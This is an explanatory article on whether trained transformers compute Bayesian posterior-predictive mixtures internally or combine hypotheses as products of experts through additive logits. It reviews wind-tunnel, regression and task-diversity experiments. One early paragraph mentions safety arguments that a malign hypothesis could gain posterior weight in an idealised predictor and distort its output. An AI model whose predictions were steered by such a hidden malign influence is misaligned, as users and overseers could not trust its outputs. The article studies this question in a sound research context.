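# Do transformers compute Bayesian mixtures internally, even though their output layer adds logits?

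## Mixtures, products and the way a transformer produces probabilities

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the tokens that come next in the training text tend to get high probabilities.

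A Bayesian mixture predicts the next token by averaging the predictions of several candidate explanations of the sequence, weighting each by its probability given the tokens so far. The last step of a transformer instead adds scores, called logits, which amounts to multiplying probabilities. The question is whether trained transformers nevertheless compute the Bayesian average internally before that step.

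### Averaging over hypotheses

A *hypothesis*, or latent task, is one possible account of the process that generates a sequence. The predictor never observes this process directly. For example, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, train small transformers on sequences of die rolls. For each sequence, they pick one biased die from a finite collection and roll it many times. The dice are the hypotheses, and the transformer receives only the rolls.

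Before the first roll, each hypothesis z has a *prior* probability π(z), which here is just the chance of picking that die. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the rolls so far, s, to give the *posterior*:

P(z | s) = π(z) · P(s | z) / Σ π(z′) · P(s | z′)

P(s | z) is the probability of those rolls if z is the true die. The denominator sums over all the dice so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

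A *mixture* is the arithmetic average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. When the weights are the posterior, the mixture is the *posterior predictive*:

P(next token is w | s) = Σ P(z | s) · P(next token is w | z, s)

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, explains that a mixture assumes one model is chosen and then generates the data alone. If each model is a hypothesis, exactly one is right. Since a mixture is an average, the probability it assigns to a token always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the individual hypotheses assign to it.

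Training should favour the posterior predictive. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the true one, a property that Karpowicz (2025) sets out in general form in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. If the sequences come from hypotheses drawn from the prior, the true distribution of the next token given the context is the posterior predictive, so no other prediction from the same context can do better on average. A network of limited size, after limited training, may not reach this optimum.

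This question matters for AI safety because some well-known arguments hold that a malign hypothesis could gain enough posterior weight inside an idealised predictor to distort its output. These arguments assume the predictor is a mixture, such as Solomonoff induction, which *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* describes as Bayesian learning over an infinite ensemble of programs. How far they apply to a real transformer depends partly on whether it contains anything like such a mixture.

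### From the residual stream to the logits

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of the architecture that most later work on its internals uses. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far.

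Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a positive weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The weights sum to one. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes the vector at each position separately through a nonlinear function.

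After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream. A matrix, the unembedding, then turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax exponentiates them and divides by their total:

p(w) = exp(ℓ(w)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v))

where ℓ(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax together make up the *additive readout*.

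If we ignore the normalisation, each logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention layer and each MLP, because the unembedding is linear and the residual stream is itself a sum. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) write out this decomposition in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* and use it to trace individual predictions. In one of their examples, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, gives "has" a higher logit than "have", and they trace the difference to the singular noun "report" earlier in the sentence.

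Now take any one part c of the stream and feed its logits alone through the softmax. The result is a distribution p_c(w) = exp(ℓ_c(w)) / Z_c, where Z_c is the total that makes it sum to one. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so exponentiating the summed logits gives the product of all the terms Z_c · p_c(w). The Z_c are the same for every token and cancel when the softmax renormalises. What remains, for m parts, is

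softmax(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)(w) = p₁(w) · … · pₘ(w) / Σ p₁(v) · … · pₘ(v)

This is a *product of experts*, Hinton's name for a prediction made by multiplying distributions and renormalising. Karpowicz proves the identity for attention heads and illustrates it with a tiny transformer that has two heads and a six-token vocabulary, run on the input "The quick brown". The first head alone would give "fox" a probability of 0.473 and each of the other five tokens 0.105. The second alone would give "dog" 0.267 and each of the others 0.147. Together they give "fox" 0.435, "dog" 0.177 and each of the other four tokens 0.097. Because 0.097 is lower than the probability either head alone gives those four tokens, no mixture of the two could produce it.

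The word "expert" can mislead here, because the distributions p_c are a bookkeeping device, and the network need not compute them separately. The list of experts also depends on how we divide the residual stream into parts. For example, counting two heads as one part changes the experts but not the output.

### What the normalisation changes

Transformers normalise vectors with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that the neighbouring matrices can absorb everything except the division, because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

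The divisor, ρ, scales every part's contribution to a logit by the same factor, 1/ρ, which raises every expert in the product to the power 1/ρ. The readout is therefore still a product of experts. All the experts become flatter as ρ grows and sharper as it shrinks.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this accounting in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. On each prompt they added up the contributions of the embedding, all the heads and all the MLPs to the difference between two candidate answers' logits, and divided by the one shared scale. The total matched the model's own difference to within 0.045 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms. A difference of one nat between two logits makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other.)

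Removing a part changes ρ, and with it the contribution of every other part, so a part's contribution at fixed ρ doesn't capture the full effect of removing it. Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each head's effect on the correct token's logit with ρ held fixed, then subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the normalisation. The two figures differed by about 49% of the average size of the effect. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the difference was zero. For newer models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3), *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) approximates the final RMSNorm as a plain rescaling at each step.

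These findings are compatible. For a given prompt, the logits split exactly into a sum of parts, each divided by the same scale. But the parts are not independent experts that can be removed one at a time, and measuring a part's contribution does not show what would happen if one intervened on it.

### Three tokens, two hypotheses

A small example shows how much the results of averaging and multiplying can differ. Suppose there are three possible next tokens and two hypotheses, A and B, each with a posterior probability of one half. A puts nearly all its probability on the first token, and B puts nearly all of its probability on the third. Both give the second token a probability of 0.09.

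| | First token | Middle token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Weighted geometric product | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| Plain product, renormalised | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 |

The mixture leaves the middle token at 0.09 because both hypotheses give it that probability. The weighted geometric product raises each distribution to the power of its weight (here a square root), multiplies the results and renormalises. This is equivalent to averaging the two hypotheses' log-probabilities and applying the softmax. It raises the middle token to 0.322, almost level with the other two, because the product reduces the share of any token that either hypothesis considers very unlikely, and the middle token is the only one that neither does. If the distributions change slightly,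 to (0.905, 0.09, 0.005) for A and the reverse for B, the product makes the middle token the most probable at 0.40, while the mixture still gives it 0.09.

If one of the two hypotheses is true, the compromise is an error that increases expected loss. In the table's example, the expected loss is 0.93 nats per token for the mixture and 1.09 for the geometric product.

The last row adds the hypotheses' full log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which corresponds to plain addition of logits. The difference matters in general, though it looks minor here. Karpowicz notes that the weights in a geometric pool with a proper Bayesian justification sum to one, whereas adding logits gives every part a weight of one. If the same piece of evidence shaped all m parts, the sum counts it m times.

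Averaging suits rival accounts of which only one holds, while adding logits is the right rule for combining independent evidence about the same event. The LessWrong post *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* illustrates this with forecasters who each hold separate information. If each arrives at odds of 2 to 1 on independent evidence, n of them together justify odds of 2ⁿ to 1. The odds multiply, so their logarithms, the *log-odds*, add. Strictly, this requires that the event started at even odds, since otherwise the sum counts the starting odds once per forecaster. Multiplication also suits constraints that must all hold, as in Hinton's similar picture of language, where one expert enforces agreement of tenses, another enforces agreement of subject and verb, and a good sentence has to satisfy both.

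Bayesian prediction first multiplies probabilities, then averages them. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition: a hypothesis's log-posterior is its log-prior plus the log-probability it assigned to each token so far, minus a constant shared by all hypotheses. A residual stream can easily compute this sum. The prediction is then an average of the hypotheses' next-token probabilities, weighted by their posteriors, and an output layer that adds logits seems poorly suited to computing it.

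### Additivity constrains only the last step

The readout multiplies whatever distributions the parts of the stream stand for. Nothing obliges those parts to stand for hypotheses. Suppose the layers before the readout have already computed the mixture and then taken its logarithm, so that the logit of each token is

ℓ(w) = log Σ P(z | s) · P(w | z, s)

If the logits are the logarithms of the mixture's probabilities, the softmax returns the mixture exactly. In the three-token example, the logits only have to put the middle token 1.62 below the other two. Averaging the hypotheses' log-probabilities puts it just 0.05 below. Both sets of logits pass through the same readout, so we can't infer from its form which set a trained network produces.

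A transformer with no layers maps the current token's embedding straight to logits. Elhage and colleagues observe that the best it can do is approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows the current one in the training text. Those frequencies are already an average over every kind of document in which the current token occurs, so they are a posterior predictive for a predictor that sees only one token of context. Training stores the approximate logarithm of this average in the parameters, so the forward pass doesn't have to average anything.

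With a longer context there are too many cases to store this way, so the network would have to compute the average each time. It has the nonlinear components to do this. Yan and colleagues prove that, given a suitable internal representation of the posterior, two more transformer blocks and a suitable unembedding can approximate the posterior predictive, including the logarithm. They state that the theorem concerns what a transformer can express, not what training finds.

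Attention heads and mixture-of-experts layers both compute weighted combinations of vectors inside the network, which are not necessarily the average of probabilities that a Bayesian mixture requires. If the vectors an attention head averages encode log-probabilities, the average leads to the geometric product. If they encode probabilities, it leads to the mixture, but the network must still take the logarithm of the result. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts layer, a common design in large models, sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, combines their outputs using routing weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. Those outputs need not be predictions, and the routing weights need not be posterior probabilities.

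There is also direct evidence that the middle of a large network doesn't hold finished logits. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate linear map with an offset for each layer, to translate that layer's stream into the format the unembedding uses. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the translated stream after the first layer ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20% of positions, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Without the translation, the unembedding recovered almost nothing until the last layers. This means the information is present early in a different format, and later layers can still transform it.

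Gao and Gao study a circuit on prompts that pair sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", where the model has to label a new sentence. Attention heads in layers 21 to 29 look up the matching label. Gao and Gao transplanted the outputs of twenty such heads from a prompt in which one example sentence had changed class, and this alone reproduced 60% of the shift in the answer. Yet when they decompose the logits on their longer prompts, attention in layers 21 to 29 directly contributes only 0.14 nats, against 0.66 from attention in the last six layers, out of a net total of 0.68 (other parts push the opposite way). The decomposition attributes each term to the component that wrote it last, although much of the computation happened earlier. Gao and Gao call it an accounting identity that does not test whether their circuit is faithful to the model. The same caution applies to inferring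 from the final sum that the model combines hypotheses as a product.

### Three claims

"Transformers compute Bayesian mixtures" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

The first claim, about behaviour, is that the network's output equals the mixture. An experimenter who built the training data knows the hypotheses and the prior, so they can compute the posterior predictive exactly and compare it with the network's probabilities. A close match is only weak evidence of how the network computes those probabilities. In the dice example, if each die's bias is instead drawn uniformly from all possible biases, the posterior predictive probability of rolling w is (n_w + 1) / (n + 6), where n is the number of rolls so far and n_w is the number that came up w. A network that only counted rolls and applied this formula would match the average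 over infinitely many dice without representing any of them.

A stronger claim is that the posterior can be decoded from the network's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple map (most often linear) fitted to predict the posterior from the residual stream. The probe must be simple because the context determines the posterior, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any complete record of the tokens, and its success would not show that the network computes the posterior. Even a linear probe can decode information that the network never uses.

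The third claim is that the decoded posterior causally determines how the network weights the predictions. Testing this requires changing the posterior inside the network, leaving the rest alone, and measuring the output. Suppose an intervention in the three-token example moves the internal posterior from even to 90% for A. If the network weights the predictions as a mixture does, the output should become (0.811, 0.09, 0.099). If it weights log-probabilities, the output should become about (0.844, 0.132, 0.023). Both rules make the first token more probable, so showing that the output moved in the expected direction isn't enough to tell them apart. The experiment also has to measure the third token's probability, which is about four times as high under the first rule.

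## How closely trained transformers match the Bayesian prediction

The claim about behaviour is the easiest of the three to test. Small transformers trained on synthetic data often produce probabilities very close to the exact posterior predictive. But on some tasks a network can reach the Bayesian answer without averaging anything, so a close match is stronger evidence of mixtures on some tasks than on others.

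### The optimum of the training loss

Fix a context s, and let p(w | s) be the true probability that the next token is w. A predictor that outputs q(w | s) has an expected cross-entropy loss on this context of

−Σ p(w | s) log q(w | s) = −Σ p(w | s) log p(w | s) + Σ p(w | s) log [p(w | s) / q(w | s)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which the predictor cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So p minimises the loss on every context, and therefore on average. When the hypotheses come from the prior, p is the posterior predictive.

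Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state this as a theorem and note that it holds for any architecture. A network's loss exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by exactly the KL divergence between the two. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use this identity to measure in bits how far trained transformers are from the optimum.

Many of the experiments use regression, where the network outputs a number and is trained to minimize squared error. The best prediction is then the posterior mean, which is the average of the hypotheses' predicted values, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

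### Early comparisons

The Bayesian reading of transformers grew out of work on in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, summarise two papers from late 2021 that shaped this reading. Xie and colleagues drew their training data from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and emit a visible symbol at each step. They showed that the error of in-context learning approaches the Bayesian optimum as the number of examples goes to infinity. Müller and colleagues, who had a practical aim, trained transformers on datasets sampled from a prior so that the networks would approximate the posterior predictive distribution for a new dataset. They called these prior-fitted networks.

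Panwar and colleagues tested whether the match holds at every prompt length by training a 12-layer transformer on regression problems of the form y = w·x with ten-dimensional inputs. The weight vector w came from one of two Gaussian distributions with equal probability. The first weight was always 3 in one distribution and −3 in the other, while the remaining nine weights varied in the same way in both. The exact posterior mean averages the predictions of the two components, and the transformer's error curve almost exactly matched this predictor's. They also queried the network at many inputs and solved for the weight vector implied by its answers, which was almost identical to the mixture's at every prompt length.

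This is good evidence that the network's answers are Bayesian, but it is consistent with both a mixture and a product. For a given prompt, the two components predict Gaussians with the same variance but different means. If we raise these Gaussians to powers that sum to one, multiply them and renormalise, we get another Gaussian whose mean is the weighted average of the two means. The mixture has a different shape but the same mean. A network trained on squared error outputs only the mean, so both rules give the same number.

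Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, developed a theory for regression mixtures of this kind. They split the expected squared error exactly into two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty about the task that even the ideal predictor cannot remove, so it doesn't depend on the network. For a simplified transformer whose attention weighs all examples equally, they show that the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

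m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

up to logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, m is the number of features the network computes from an example, d is the dimension of an example and α describes how smooth the Bayesian predictor is. More features let the network approximate the predictor better, but they also take more data to learn.

In experiments with an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer, a formula combining pN and N accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas using only N or only p accounted for 3% and 2%. The bound assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest training loss. It also covers only the model's outputs, so "provably Bayesian" in the title means the predictions converge to the posterior mean.

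Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that, when the task families are distinguishable, the posterior probability of the wrong families shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Once one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, averaging the predictions, multiplying them with posterior weights and picking the most probable hypothesis all give nearly the same answer. A test for mixtures can therefore distinguish these rules only in contexts that leave substantial uncertainty, and there may be just a few of these at the start of each sequence.

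### The wind-tunnel experiments

Agarwal and colleagues built what they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, tasks in which the exact answer is known and there are far too many hypotheses to memorise.

In the bijection task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves, drawn from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. The transformer receives input-output pairs and predicts the output for the next input. Since no two inputs share an output, the exact Bayesian prediction for a new input after k different pairs is 1/(20 − k) for each unseen output and zero for the others. On new inputs, a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average KL divergence of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats from the exact prediction. On repeated inputs, which only require looking up the earlier pair, the divergence was below 10⁻⁶.

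In the other main task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header at the start encodes the model's transition and emission probabilities, so what remains unknown is the state. A Bayesian predictor can track it with the forward algorithm:

b_t(j) ∝ P(o_t | j) · Σ P(j | i) · b_{t−1}(i)

Here b_t(j) is the probability of state j after t symbols, o_t is the latest symbol, and the sum runs over the previous states i. At each step the algorithm applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, then reweights each state by the probability that it emits the new symbol. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences of 20 steps, came within 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats of the exact distribution.

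Agarwal and colleagues compare sequence lengths and architectures by the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian prediction. This is a weaker test than KL divergence, because different distributions can have the same entropy. The bijection transformer's error by this measure was 0.003 bits. The results for hidden Markov models follow.

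| Entropy error in bits | 20 steps (as in training) | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer without attention in the top two layers | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| MLP of the same size | 0.409 | not reported | 0.402 |

The full transformer's error grows with length but doesn't jump at step 20, the training length. This suggests that the network learned an update it can keep applying, rather than a procedure tied to that length. The transformer in the second row, which Agarwal and colleagues trained separately, is also very accurate at 20 steps, but by 50 steps its predictions bear little relation to the exact ones. Testing only at the training length would have shown just a small difference between the two networks.

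The MLP in the last row has no attention or recurrence and receives the whole context as one flat input. It also failed on bijections, with an error of 1.85 bits. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that compresses the past into a fixed-size state, did well on bijections (0.009 bits, against 0.007 for the transformer in the same comparison), but its error of 0.411 bits on hidden Markov models was no better than the MLP's. Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose updates depend more flexibly on the input, had a lower error on hidden Markov models than the transformer (0.024 bits against 0.049). Models without attention can therefore also agree closely with the Bayesian prediction.

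The hidden Markov figures warrant some caution. The transformer's 0.049 bits in the architecture comparison is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits in the table above. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the comparison used a different transformer, though it was nearly the same size. They describe the target as the next symbol in one place and as the current hidden state in another. They also report an average total variation distance of 0.018 between the network's distribution and the exact one, which is too large for their KL figure. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats allows a total variation distance of at most 0.007, or 0.015 if the distance is defined without the usual factor of one half. These problems don't overturn the contrast between architectures, but they make the claim that the match is exact to three or four decimal places less secure.

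### Which tasks require averaging

A network can solve the bijection task with additive logits alone. It can start with equal logits for all 20 symbols and, for each pair in the context, add a large negative number to the logit of that pair's output. After five pairs, 15 symbols keep their original logit, and the softmax gives each of them 1/15. If the penalty is 10 nats, the five excluded symbols have a combined probability of about 0.0015%. This is a product of experts in which each pair contributes one expert that rules out one symbol.

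The resulting prediction equals the average over all the mappings that fit the context, but the network can compute it from just the set of outputs seen so far, without representing any mapping. The LSTM's success is consistent with this, since a fixed-size state can easily store such a set. So although the bijection result is the cleanest in the study, it is not evidence that transformers average over hypotheses.

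The hidden Markov task does require an average. The forward algorithm sums over the previous states, and the logarithm of that sum does not split into a separate term for each state. This holds whether the target is the next symbol or the hidden state. Averaging logarithms instead would give the wrong answer, though sometimes the error is small. For example, if there are two symbols, and two equally probable states give the first symbol probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.60 and the weighted geometric product gives it 0.62, a divergence of about 0.0009 nats. Agarwal and colleagues compared the transformer with exact Bayes and with other architectures, but not with a geometric rule, so we don't know how clearly their result excludes one.

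They also ran a regression task that separates the mixture from the weighted geometric product, because the network had to output a whole distribution over 41 bins. The mixture's variance is the noise variance plus the uncertainty about the regression weights, whereas the product has only the noise variance. The transformer came within 0.034 nats of the exact distribution, a looser match than in the discrete tasks, while the MLP was 0.22 nats away.

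*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) provides a much sharper test. Half of its sequences come from a rotation, which adds the same number to every input modulo 16. The other half come from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the 16 symbols. Any first pair fits some rotation, so the two classes are still equally probable after it. For the next input, the rotation class predicts a single output with certainty, while the other class spreads its probability evenly over the 15 unseen outputs. The mixture therefore gives the rotation's output a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/15 = 0.533 and each of the other 14 outputs 0.033. The weighted geometric product gives the rotation's output a probability of one, because the rotation class assigns zero to everything else. The mixture has an entropy of about 2.8 bits, and the product has an entropy of zero.

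A transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits on this task. The error fell to 0.008 bits with 25 million parameters and 0.005 with 152 million. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the rotations with involutions (mappings where if a goes to b, then b goes to a), the smallest transformer was within 0.011 bits, and the class posterior implied by its output probabilities was off by 0.004 on average. The result also held for a choice between involutions and mappings made up of three-symbol cycles, where neither class contains the other, so the network can't simply favour the more specific one until the evidence contradicts it. These errors are small enough to rule out the geometric product and show that the network's output in this task is a mixture.

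Even here, we can't tell from the output how the network computes it. The logit for the rotation's output must exceed those for the other unseen outputs by ln 16 = 2.77 after one pair and by ln 211 = 5.35 after two pairs that fit the same rotation. This difference depends only on the number of pairs, so a network could check whether all the pairs so far fit one rotation and, if they do, add a memorised number to that output's logit. It would output the exact mixture without representing the probability of either class.

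Dalal and colleagues also found a case where training misses the optimum by a wide margin. They relabelled the 16 symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a header giving the new order. This changes only the labels in the Bayesian answer, but the error was 1.28 bits for the 2.8-million-parameter transformer and 1.17 bits for one with 316 million parameters. A transformer trained only to translate labels into numbers did so perfectly, so reading the header was not the obstacle. When the task was to translate and then add, accuracy reached 18.6%, against 6.25% for guessing. With a relabelling that stayed the same in all sequences, the error dropped to 0.009 bits. Transformers handled involutions well even when the labels changed every time, and a network can recognise these by matching symbols, without any arithmetic. Even with the same hypotheses, then, whether a transformer reaches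 the Bayesian prediction depends on whether it can learn the computation needed to use the evidence.

### Inside the wind-tunnel models

Agarwal and colleagues also found that removing any single layer of the bijection transformer raised its entropy error more than tenfold. Removing one particular attention head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head. In that layer, the keys (the vectors that a head compares with a query to decide where to attend) were closer to orthogonal than random vectors are. The average absolute cosine similarity between the keys of different symbols was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. In deeper layers, attention increasingly concentrated on symbols that were still possible.

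They also compared the bijection network at training steps 100,000 and 150,000. The attention patterns hardly changed, but the outputs of the attention heads for nearly resolved cases spread out along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the exact answer, and the predictions late in the sequence improved. Linear probes trained to predict this entropy from the residual stream became more accurate mostly because of the MLPs, and less because of attention. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the first layer sets up a "hypothesis frame", the middle layers eliminate hypotheses and the late layers refine the precision, with attention routing information and the MLPs doing most of the numerical computation.

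The "hypotheses" in this account are the 20 symbols, not the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ mappings. For a new input, the entropy of the exact answer depends only on how many pairs came before, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by that count. Near-orthogonal keys are useful for looking up which symbols have already appeared. All of this is consistent with the elimination procedure described above, which does not average over mappings. Removing heads and layers shows that the network needs them, but does not show which quantity they compute. Hidden Markov models are better suited to looking for a posterior, and other experiments have searched the residual stream directly for belief states.

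### Predictions under altered conditions

If a network only approximates the Bayesian predictor on typical training sequences, there is no reason to expect it to make the predictor's mistakes on unusual ones. Feder and Urbanke tested this with transformers of up to 26 million parameters. In one set-up, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values. Each value has eight possibilities and follows its own Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one. A Bayesian predictor that knows this structure can learn two small transition tables instead of one large one.

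After training, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the 64 labels so that the pairs no longer followed two independent chains. A flexible learner would eventually learn the new transitions, but the Bayesian predictor cannot, because it considers only hypotheses with two independent chains. In theory, this causes a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. Such sequences are so improbable under the training distribution that the training loss hardly constrains what a network does with them. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than another close match on ordinary test data would be.

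In another of their experiments, each sequence comes from one of three families of 64-token sources, and the Bayesian predictor averages the families' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. After four tokens, when the family is often still uncertain, four-layer transformers from two training runs were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of this average.

The match depends on the network's capacity and training. In a harder version of the paired-value task with 16 tokens, the assignment of tokens to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer transformers was 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true source, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that does not model the pairs. For eight-layer transformers with more training, the gap was 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits for the Bayesian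 predictor that models the pairs.

Feder and Urbanke say that matching the Bayesian loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. They suggest that attention might instead collect a summary of the context, such as counts, and the MLPs might apply a learned formula that turns the summary into a forecast. The simplest case is the dice example, where adding one to each count gives the exact Bayesian prediction.

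### The task-diversity threshold

The experiments above used either a few hypotheses or a new one for almost every sequence, so it was clear which prior the network should have. If the training data instead reuse a large but finite set of tasks, the network could learn either the prior over exactly those tasks or the broader distribution they were drawn from.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this choice. Their tasks are noisy linear regressions with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 examples. They drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution and used only those for training. The optimal predictor for the training data then estimates the weights as

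ŵ = Σ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that training vector wᵢ makes on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. This is the posterior mean over the M training tasks. For tasks drawn afresh from the Gaussian, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, which fits the weights by least squares with a penalty on large values.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer matched the posterior mean over those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. It then did worse than the posterior mean on the training tasks, where the posterior mean is optimal, but much better than the posterior mean on new tasks.

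Training on more sequences per task moved the transformer back towards the optimum for its training tasks only when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, more sequences per task made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though its training loss was then higher than the best possible. A four-layer transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². The threshold rose to about 2¹⁵ for 16-dimensional problems and 2¹⁶ for 32-dimensional ones. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, lowered the threshold.

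Raventós and colleagues considered whether the network might only be storing its training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each training vector with a small Gaussian centered on it, chose the width that worked best on new tasks, and computed the posterior mean under that prior. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this posterior mean.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. Ridge regression is itself the posterior mean under the Gaussian prior, so above the threshold the transformer behaves like a Bayesian predictor with a broader prior than its training data supported. Its output there equals an average over infinitely many weight vectors, not over the tasks in the training data, and ridge regression obtains that average from a matrix formula without enumerating the vectors.

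The departure from the optimum may increase prediction error only slightly. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that ridge regression is approximately optimal even for the training distribution when the number of tasks is large.

The transition appears in several settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in every setting tested, including one where the network predicts draws from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds the same pattern for tasks that lie between two training tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks do about as well as the posterior mean over their training tasks, and transformers trained on many do better than that mean. For Markov chains with 8 to 1,024 different transition matrices, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning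 in transformers* (2026) shows that one of four predictors, two memorising and two generalising, describes the network well throughout training. Yan and colleagues also distinguish two modes of inference, one of which retrieves training tasks.

It is less clear whether the broader prior is permanent. Raventós and colleagues found that small transformers trained on fewer tasks than the threshold first approached ridge regression and later turned away from it. Up to about 2¹⁰ tasks, the number of training steps before this turn grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, they saw no turn within two million training steps. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers the prior and posterior implicit in a transformer by repeatedly sampling from the model's own predictions, and finds the same temporary generalisation with 32 tasks.

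*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) offers an explanation based on a solvable model of documents generated from a set of topics. Learning the individual topics takes more data when there are more of them, but the data needed to learn the general solution stays the same. With enough topics, the general solution appears first, lasts longer the more topics there are, and is then replaced by the specialised one. If transformers behave the same way, the threshold partly reflects how long the experimenters trained them. Raventós and colleagues' longest runs showed no switch to the specialised solution above the threshold, which is some evidence against this, but a finite run can't rule out a later switch.

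### Equal accuracy from different computations

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of network that reach similar accuracy in different ways. In an ordinary transformer, the new input can attend directly to the examples. The network can therefore take a shortcut and average the examples' outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new one, without ever estimating the task. The other network blocks this shortcut by compressing the examples into a short vector and predicting from only that vector and the new input.

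On data like the training data, the two networks did about equally well across regression, classification and reasoning tasks, with the ordinary transformer slightly ahead. In most tasks, a linear map could recover the true latent variable, such as the regression weights, from the compressed vector. Mittal and colleagues then searched both networks for activations they could alter to change the output as if the latent variable had been different. They found such activations in the compressed vector but not in the ordinary transformer. The search may have missed some, and these networks made a prediction for a single query instead of for every next token. Still, the result shows that networks with nearly equal accuracy can respond very differently to intervention.

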